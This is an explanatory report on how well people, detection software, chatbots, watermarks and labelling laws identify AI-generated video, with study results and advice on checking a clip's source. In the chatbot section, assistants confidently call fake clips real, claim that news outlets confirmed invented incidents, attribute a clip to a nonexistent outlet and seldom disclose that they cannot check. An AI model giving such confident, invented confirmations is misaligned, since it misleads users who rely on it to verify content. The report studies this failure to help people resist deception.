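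The most detailed test of newsworthy scenes is *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, published in August 2026. The researchers collected 675 public videos of events such as disasters, wars, accidents, disease outbreaks and rocket launches, cut them into scenes and kept 1,830 real clips. They then used nine generators to make new versions from the first frame of each clip and a description of what followed. This imitates a forger who takes a news photograph and invents the next few seconds. The generated clips kept much of the original layout, lighting and camera style because they began with a real frame.

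Twenty students reviewed 17,850 clips without sound. Three of them judged each clip as "real", "uncertain" or "generated", which gave 53,550 judgments. The students could replay a clip and look at a sheet of 16 still frames from it.

They were right in 60.3% of judgments on generated clips and 71.9% of judgments on real ones. The other judgments on real clips were "generated" (22.8%) and "uncertain" (5.3%). If "uncertain" counts as not calling a clip generated, the overall d′ is about 1.0, somewhat above the 0.77 in DF26.

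Results differed widely between generators. The fourth column gives the result of applying Bayes' rule to each generator. The last column shows the share of clips that all five reviewers accepted as real, after two more people had checked the most convincing ones.

| Generator | Judged generated | Judged real | Rise in the odds of "real" when a clip looks real | Fooled all five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
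| Seedance 2.0 | 40.7% | 51.9% | 1.4 times | 10.4% |
| Kling | 45.1% | 47.7% | 1.5 times | 8.9% |
| HappyHorse | 55.9% | 37.2% | 1.9 times | 4.1% |
| Runway | 59.7% | 34.8% | 2.1 times | 4.1% |
| Hailuo | 63.0% | 31.8% | 2.3 times | 2.6% |
| LTX | 64.6% | 30.3% | 2.4 times | 2.7% |
| Wan 2.2 Lightning | 66.6% | 28.5% | 2.5 times | 2.2% |
| Wan 2.2 | 67.5% | 27.0% | 2.7 times | 1.1% |
| OmniWeaving | 75.8% | 19.5% | 3.7 times | 0.5% |

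As generators improve, the number in the fourth column approaches 1. At 1, a realistic picture is no evidence that a clip is real, and viewers can judge only by how plausible the scene is and where the clip came from. Seedance 2.0 was already close to 1 in this test, and ByteDance has since released version 2.5.

In total, 633 generated clips fooled all five reviewers, some of them probably by chance. In the first round, all three reviewers accepted 1,080 clips as real. If every clip from a given generator had been equally convincing, chance alone would have produced about 780 such clips.

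The ranking of the generators is more robust. It stayed the same when the researchers left out any one reviewer, and all 20 reviewers were better at spotting clips from the four open generators than from the five commercial ones. The comparison is slightly uneven because the commercial companies' safety filters blocked some scenes, so reviewers saw 1,522 clips from Seedance 2.0 but 1,828 from each open generator.

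The test may have been easier than real life in several ways. The generated clips lasted no more than eight seconds, while the real ones lasted up to 15 and averaged about ten, so any clip longer than eight seconds was real. Each reviewer also judged almost 2,700 clips and often saw several versions of the same scene. Accuracy varied widely between reviewers. One recognised 18.8% of the generated clips and another 87.5%, while the share of real clips that reviewers accepted as real ranged from 13.7% to 93.3%.

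About 90% of the clips in the test were generated, so when the reviewers called a clip generated, they were right about 96% of the time. If only 10% had been generated, equally skilled reviewers would have been right about 23% of the time when they called a clip generated.

The researchers also simulated the spread of a clip on social media, but tested detection software instead of people. They took 150 of the real clips and the matching clips from all nine generators, compressed them twice, halved their width and height, reduced them to 8 frames a second and added an invented news badge in the top right corner. Five versions of AI models trained to detect generated video recognised 46.0% of the generated clips in their original form and 1.4% after all these changes.

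Adding the badge after compression reduced the share of generated clips that the models recognised from 29.9% to 14.0%, and raised the share of real clips they accepted from 79.1% to 88.5%. The badge was about a tenth as wide as the picture and contained no evidence of where the clip came from. People may react to a news logo in the same way, but the study did not test this.

### Has anyone tested plausibility directly?

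None of the studies here showed two groups the same footage with a more believable premise for one than for the other. In the crisis-event study, every generated clip had the same premise as the real clip it copied, and viewers saw no caption or account name. The results therefore show how well people judge the pictures in newsworthy clips, but not how much the story influences them.

Sarfraz and colleagues tested this a little more directly by varying the theme of their clips. When a generator had extended real footage beyond its original edges, viewers identified landscapes as generated 61% of the time, but historical scenes only 32% of the time. They also called 36% of all the real clips generated, so the extended historical scenes aroused no more suspicion than real footage. Old film is often grainy and jerky, which may have hidden the joins. But the landscape and historical figures each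 rest on just two clips, and a historical scene is not necessarily more plausible than a landscape.

Earlier research on deepfakes also provides indirect evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a finding that people were less likely to spot a deepfake when they agreed with its content. Agreement is related to plausibility but differs from it, since a voter may enjoy a video of a rival politician taking a bribe and still find it unlikely.

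Expectations also affect how people examine a clip. Shi and colleagues suggest that someone who suspects a clip searches for oddities that would confirm the suspicion. If so, a believable premise would make viewers more inclined to believe a fake from the start and give them less reason to search it for errors. The eye-tracking study did not vary the premise, so this remains a hypothesis.

Researchers could run a simple, direct test with one generated clip of a flooded street. They could tell half the viewers that it shows a town with a flood warning, and the other half that it shows a desert town on a dry day. Repeating this with real flood footage would show whether the caption changes how well people tell real clips from generated ones, or only how often they answer "real".

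### Does a synthetic presenter make a message less credible?

Recognising a fake and believing its message are separate matters. A viewer may think a presenter looks artificial and still accept the information.

Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, studied this with an educational video about viruses. In one experiment, 365 US adults each watched one of four versions of the same seven-minute lecture. One was the original recording of the presenter, and the others had an AI-made face, an AI-made voice or both. Viewers rated how accurate, authentic and believable the message was, from 1 to 7.

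The recorded version scored 6.18 and the version with a synthetic face and voice scored 5.64. Changing only the face or only the voice made no statistically significant difference. Viewers learned about the same amount from every version, according to tests before and after the video.

The loss of credibility was modest, considering that 54% of those who saw the fully synthetic version said someone had digitally altered the video, compared with 14% for the original. On average, viewers of the synthetic version still rated its credibility well above the middle of the scale.

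Poor picture quality had a similar effect on real footage. In another experiment, with 333 people, Wegmann and colleagues laid a faint, slightly mistimed copy of the picture over the recording. Credibility fell from 6.2 to 5.8, although the words were identical. Visible flaws may therefore lower trust whether or not AI caused them. If so, generators that produce fewer flaws should reduce a message's credibility less than these did.

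The 2023 experiments used older face-animation software and only one lecture by an unknown presenter. The lecture's subject was uncontroversial and its claims were true. People might respond very differently to a false claim about a politician.

### Do warnings cancel the effect?

A warning reduces the influence of a fake video, but many people still rely on what they saw. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 673 people in total.

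In the first two experiments, people watched a hidden-camera video of a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe. The fake version was a face swap. In the third, the video showed a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, and the fake was made from scratch with generative AI. Some people first read a specific warning that the video had been identified as a deepfake. Others read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or received no warning. A control group in the first two experiments saw the official's video with background noise over the incriminating words.

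The table shows how many people thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| | Bribe, experiment 1 | Bribe, experiment 2 | Eating meat, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, no warning | – | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Fake, general warning | – | 62.5% | – |
| Fake, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real, no warning | – | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real, general warning | – | 82.1% | – |
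| Real, wrongly called a deepfake | – | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Confession covered by noise | 12.0% | 10.4% | – |

Without a warning, the fake confessions persuaded about as many people as the real ones. The specific warning helped considerably, but roughly half the people who read it still relied on the video.

Disbelief in the warning does not explain all of this. In the three experiments, 54%, 45% and 50% of people who had read a warning and agreed that the video was fake still judged the person guilty because of it. (The 45% includes people who had read only the general warning.) Under Bayes' rule, a confession known to be fake should not change a viewer's belief, which the control groups suggest was initially close to "impossible to say".

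Another possible explanation is that people answered as they would about a film, because the setting was fictional. A film audience knows that an actor is playing the thief but still calls the character guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. A stronger test would use a real person and a claim that viewers could check.

Warnings also affected judgments of real footage. In the second experiment, the general warning lowered the average guilt rating for the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49, on a scale from −3 to +3, but did not make people significantly more likely to think the video was fake. The researchers therefore recommend avoiding general warnings.

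### Do people act on what they see?

There is good evidence that generated clips fool people and some evidence that fakes change their beliefs, but very little evidence about what people do afterwards. The crisis-event study measured only whether viewers recognised generated clips. Wegmann and colleagues measured credibility and learning, and Clark and Lewandowsky measured beliefs about invented people. None of these studies recorded votes, purchases, donations or real sharing.

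What people say they would do is also weak evidence and may not change with their beliefs. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a study in which AI labels made people less likely to believe online content but hardly changed how likely they said they were to engage with it. The collapse in traffic for the baby and the living statue suggests that engagement can fall when belief does, but it is a single case, and X may have shown the post to fewer people after the correction.

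Sharing a video does not prove that someone believes it either. Novak describes a popular joke in which people post absurd AI videos, such as a man riding an elephant off a ramp, and imagine their parents falling for them. These clips spread because almost nobody believes them. So the number of reshares of a war video can't show how many people believed it, since some may have shared it to mock it, ask about it or warn others.

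## Can software, chatbots or labels do what the eye cannot?

Trained software catches some generated clips that people take for real, but it can fail badly on clips from a generator it wasn't trained on. Chatbots have done poorly unless the clip had a visible watermark. A hidden mark or signed record can settle where a clip came from, but many clips have neither, so viewers often still have to trace the source themselves.

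### How a detector scores a clip

Developers train a detector by giving a neural network many clips labelled real or fake. They adjust the network until its output, a suspicion score, matches the labels as closely as possible. Detectors differ mainly in what they measure.

Some detectors score still frames. For the frame-based detectors in DF26, Shykula and colleagues took 32 evenly spaced frames from each clip and averaged the scores. Averaging works well for traces that run through the whole clip, such as a faint pattern in the texture, but badly for brief errors. If one frame scores 1.0 and the other 31 score 0.1, the average is only 0.13.

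Other detectors measure change between frames. *VideoVeritas* (Tan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes one called D3, which uses second-order differences, roughly the acceleration of the picture. If a feature of the image has values of 10, 12 and 15 in three successive frames, it changes first by 2 and then by 3, so the second-order difference is 1. Real and generated clips tend to have different patterns of second-order differences.

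Older methods look for signals from the body, such as blinking, head position and the slight change in skin colour with each heartbeat. According to *Is this real?*, their accuracy on deepfakes ranged from 50% to 96%, and they need sharp, high-resolution video.

### What AUROC means

Someone has to choose the threshold, the suspicion score above which a clip is flagged as generated. A lower threshold catches more generated clips but also flags more real ones. Researchers therefore often report AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen generated clip gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one.

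Suppose three generated clips score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two real clips score 0.5 and 0.2. The generated clip scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one generated and one real clip, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%. A result below 50% means the detector tends to give higher scores to real clips than to generated ones.

### Old training data and new generators

Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces. They compared the detectors' results on CelebDF++, which also consists mainly of face swaps and re-animated faces, with their results on the fully generated clips in DF26. Five of the nine detectors are listed below.

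| Detector | What it examines | AUROC on CelebDF++ | AUROC on DF26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | Motion | 94.3% | 49.8% |
| PwTF-DVD | Motion | 92.3% | 63.1% |
| GenD-PE | Frames | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| DFD-HR | Frames | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Effort | Frames | 78.7% | 44.0% |

DFD-FCG scored best on the older kind of fake but did no better than guessing on the new kind. GenD-PE did best on DF26, with an AUROC of 69.7%. The student viewers' d′ of 0.77 corresponds to an AUROC of about 71%, so the best detector was roughly as good as they were.

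GenD-PE is not accurate enough to screen a feed. When its threshold is set so that both error rates are equal, it misjudges 35.9% of both real and generated clips. In a feed of 1,000 clips, 100 of them generated, it would flag about 64 generated clips and 323 real ones. Only about one in six flagged clips would be generated.

The averages also hide large differences between generators.

| Clips from | GenD-PE | PwTF-DVD | Effort |
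|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 66.5% | 34.5% | 13.6% |
| Veo 3.1 | 76.6% | 26.7% | 21.3% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, from text | 82.7% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Wan 2.2, from text | 58.6% | 92.9% | 30.4% |
| LTX 2.3, from a picture | 81.5% | 79.5% | 61.6% |

The detector PwTF-DVD was excellent on Wan 2.2 but did worse than guessing on Veo 3.1. When a Grok clip was paired with real footage, another detector, Effort, gave the Grok clip the lower suspicion score about 86% of the time. One possible reason is that a detector trained on face swaps learns to react to blurred or patched faces, and real footage may resemble those more than a clean generated clip does.

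The LTX clips are the best evidence that software can find traces people can't see. Viewers called these clips fake about as rarely as they called real footage fake, yet three detectors reached AUROCs of 79.5% to 83.8%. Compression may explain some of this, because clips from the open generators had much lower bitrates than the real ones. But HunyuanVideo's clips also had low bitrates, and the detector PwTF-DVD stayed close to chance on them.

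### What happened after retraining

Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on newer clips to find out how much of the failure came from old training data. Each time, they used clips of official statements that one open generator had made from a starting picture. The training set was very small because this category has only 71 real clips. They then tested the detector on the other two kinds of scene, direct-to-camera clips and studio interviews. The table gives AUROC for the commercial generators and the average over all ten generator settings.

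| Training clips | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Kling 3.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ (original) | 66.5% | 76.6% | 88.3% | 71.0% | 76.0% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 96.8% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 69.9% | 82.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.5% | 80.5% | 87.8% | 50.6% | 76.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7% | 73.0% | 74.3% | 65.5% | 72.3% |

After training on the HunyuanVideo clips, the detector scored at least 93% on three commercial generators absent from its training data. Old training data was therefore a large part of the problem, and a few dozen newer clips could fix much of it.

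The other rows make the fix look much less dependable. The score on Kling 3.0 clips stayed near 70% in the best case and fell to chance after training on Wan 2.2. Training on LTX 2.3 lowered the average score and even the score on LTX's own picture-based clips, from 86.5% to 78.5%. Nobody could have told from the training clips alone which choice would help. A company that updates its detector today can't know whether it will work on a generator released next month until it has clips from that generator to test.

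Van Lierop, Najdenkoska and colleagues (2026), in *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025*, analysed more than 400 studies and found that most new methods address two problems: generators missing from the training data, and files that have been compressed or otherwise changed, like those the software failed on in the crisis-event study. They found the methods hard to compare because the studies use such different test collections. Tan and colleagues add that two widely used collections consist mostly of clips from outdated generators, and that the unsteady motion in these clips makes them easier to detect.

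A newer type of detector is a language model that also accepts video and explains its verdict. Tan and colleagues found that one of these, Skyra, missed many clips that a viewer could reject because the events in them contradict well-known facts. Skyra's developers had trained it to point out artefacts. Tan and colleagues first trained their own detector on simpler visual tasks, such as counting circles, squares and triangles pasted into videos, and they report more balanced results across different kinds of clip.

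### Do chatbots recognise generated video?

Many people ask a chatbot whether a clip is real. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested this for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They used Sora to make 20 videos supporting claims known to be false, and gave each one to three chatbots with and without Sora's visible watermark. They asked "Is this real?" and "Is this AI-generated?" about every video, so each chatbot gave 40 answers for the watermarked videos and 40 for the unwatermarked ones.

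| | Failed without watermark | Failed with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

Refusals to answer count as failures here. The test included no real videos, so a chatbot that answered "AI" every time would have had a perfect score, and the test didn't measure how often the chatbots would call real footage fake.

Some of the wrong answers were about the story rather than the picture. When asked about a video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old child, ChatGPT and Gemini both replied that news sources confirmed the incident or were consistent with it. Such answers make a believable premise seem more authoritative. Even a visible watermark could mislead a chatbot. Grok attributed one watermarked clip to "Sora News", an outlet that doesn't exist.

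The chatbots rarely disclosed that they couldn't check. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. An OpenAI representative told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated.

*VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with people. ASMR videos show close-ups of tapping, brushing or cutting, with soft sounds that many viewers find relaxing. They are hard to generate well because hands touch materials constantly and every touch should make the right noise.

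Ten people judged real clips and clips generated by Veo 3.1 Fast, Wan 2.2, Open-Sora 2 and HunyuanVideo, with sound where there was any, and averaged 87.5% accuracy. The paper's figures are consistent with a small test in which people caught 37 of 40 generated clips and misjudged 7 of 40 real ones. Those counts would give a d′ of about 2.4, far above the 0.77 for clips of people talking.

The best AI model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was 70.6% accurate, and GPT-5 was 55.8% accurate. Gemini came close to people on the Veo clips (77.9% against 81.3%) but was far behind on those from Wan 2.2 (57.7% against 86.3%). But the models received only eight frames from each video, or one every 2.5 seconds in a 20-second clip, which is too few to show most errors of movement. Adding sound raised accuracy by about five points on clips from Veo 3.1 and Sora 2.

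Watermarks made a much larger difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 96% of the Sora 2 clips with OpenAI's watermark as AI-generated, and 25% of those without it. In one of these clips, a tomato kept its shape after a knife had sliced it. People noticed such errors immediately, but the models often missed them.

Both tests cover chatbots available by January 2026, and later ones may do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than the Gemini models in *VideoASMR-Bench*, still did badly in the MOZAIC test of fake pictures and voices.

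### Signed records and hidden watermarks

A provenance record gives a clip's origin, which detectors and chatbots have to infer from its content. The main standard for these records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

A camera, editing program or generator that supports C2PA computes a short code from the file, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the content. It stores the hash with details such as the name of the tool and the time, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can open the file in a free viewer, which recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If both checks pass, the viewer shows who signed the file and confirms that it hasn't changed since.

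A camera can produce a valid signed record for footage of a staged scene or of a screen playing a generated clip, so the signature does not prove that the caption is true.

A hidden watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Google's SynthID makes small changes that people don't notice but Google's software can detect, and Google designed it to survive edits such as cropping. In five NewsGuard tests, Gemini recognised every image from Google's own image generator with the visible mark removed. Gemini did badly on Sora's videos because, as Google told NewsGuard, Google offered this check only for content made with its own AI.

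Software can strip marks when it re-encodes a file, and people can remove them on purpose. A missing mark is stronger evidence that a clip is real when more generated clips still have their marks on reaching the viewer. Suppose no real clips have the mark and, before checking for it, a viewer thinks a clip is 50% likely to be generated.

| Generated clips that still have a readable mark | Chance that the clip is generated, if the check finds no mark |
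|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 10% | 47% |

The percentages in the first column are invented, but the last row is probably closest to everyday use. A tool that recognises one company's mark can't identify clips from other generators. A missing camera signature is also weak evidence of a fake, because most cameras and phones in use don't add one.

Finding a mark is much stronger evidence, though it may mean only that someone used AI to change a real video. California's law therefore requires the hidden record to show whether an AI system created the content or altered it.

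### Which labelling laws apply in December 2026?

The EU, California and China all now require hidden marks, but they differ on what viewers get to see.

| | Hidden mark from the generator | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December for older systems | For deepfakes, since 2 August 2026 |
| California | Since August 2026 | Large platforms must show provenance data from 1 January 2027 |
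| China | Since 1 September 2025 | Since 1 September 2025 |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format, as FEDIL's *AI Act update* explains, while those who use a system to make a deepfake must disclose it. The Act defines a deepfake as any AI-made or altered media that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. The Act generally doesn't cover people who use AI for private, non-professional purposes, so someone who posts a fake clip for fun may have no duty to label it.

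A July amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI to December 2027, but the transparency duties went ahead, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Generators on the market before 2 August had four more months to add hidden marks. That period has just ended, as iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported on 2 December. A code of practice describes steps for companies, but it is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

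*Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency". Even if a company fully complies with the marking rule, someone who receives the image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark without a tool that reads it.

California revised its AI Transparency Act through SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), companies must offer a free tool that accepts an uploaded file or a link and reports whether their own system created or altered the content. The hidden record must include the company, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible.

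The revision extended the law to generators with fewer than a million monthly users. It also dropped the duty to offer users an optional visible label, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes. Californians will therefore see little change on screen for now, and the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* says that websites will "look much the same".

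From 1 January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data in a file and may not knowingly remove it, under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1*, as published by Public.Law. Requirements for camera makers start in 2028, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content go further. Generators must put a record in the file's metadata and a visible label on any video that could mislead the public. Platforms must look for the record and tell viewers if they find it. They must also label clips as suspected AI content if they detect other signs of generation.

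Requiring labels by law does not guarantee that they appear. Before the EU and Californian rules, AI Forensics found that at least half of AI content had no label, which is a useful baseline for measuring whether the rules work. People who run an open-weights generator on their own computers may be able to leave out the marks, and these laws are hard to enforce against an anonymous user.

### Checking one clip by its source

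One of NewsGuard's Sora videos appears to show a Delta Air Lines employee removing a passenger from a plane for wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat. All three chatbots said it was real. The premise is believable, the clip is short, and the cabin has few reflections or falling objects to measure. Suppose it turns up in someone's feed without a watermark.

The first thing to check is the account that posted the clip. Someone who filmed it would have been on the flight, so their posts might name the airport, date or flight number, or include other pictures from the trip. If the account mainly reposts viral videos, its owner probably didn't film the clip and may not know who did.

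Next, the viewer can look for the earliest upload by running a reverse image search on three or four clear frames and sorting the results by date. An older copy may be longer, have an AI label or come from an account that openly makes AI videos. If a copy is older than the event in the caption, the caption is false, as it was when people presented footage of a tanker collision as the attack on the Touska. The search can miss copies in private groups, so the oldest result isn't necessarily the original.

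The last check is for independent footage. A plane may carry 150 people, many with phones, and a dispute like this would attract attention. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a second recording or a named witness would emerge within a day for 80% of real incidents like this, but for only 2% of invented ones. If nothing has emerged after a day, the odds that the clip is real fall to about a fifth of what they were (0.20/0.98), so a 50% chance becomes 17%. By comparison, if viewers as skilled as the DF26 students decide that a clip looks fake, the odds should fall only to about half of what they were.

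A second recording would raise the odds 40-fold if it is independent. Ten accounts posting the same clip count as one source. A forger could generate a second angle, so the viewer should compare details such as the seat rows, the passengers' clothes and the order of events. If a chatbot says that news outlets have confirmed the story, the viewer should find their reports and check that they describe the same incident.

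A lack of other footage means much less for a scene in somebody's kitchen, where nobody else would have been filming. If checks on the account and the earliest upload also turn up nothing, the clip remains unconfirmed, even if it looks real.
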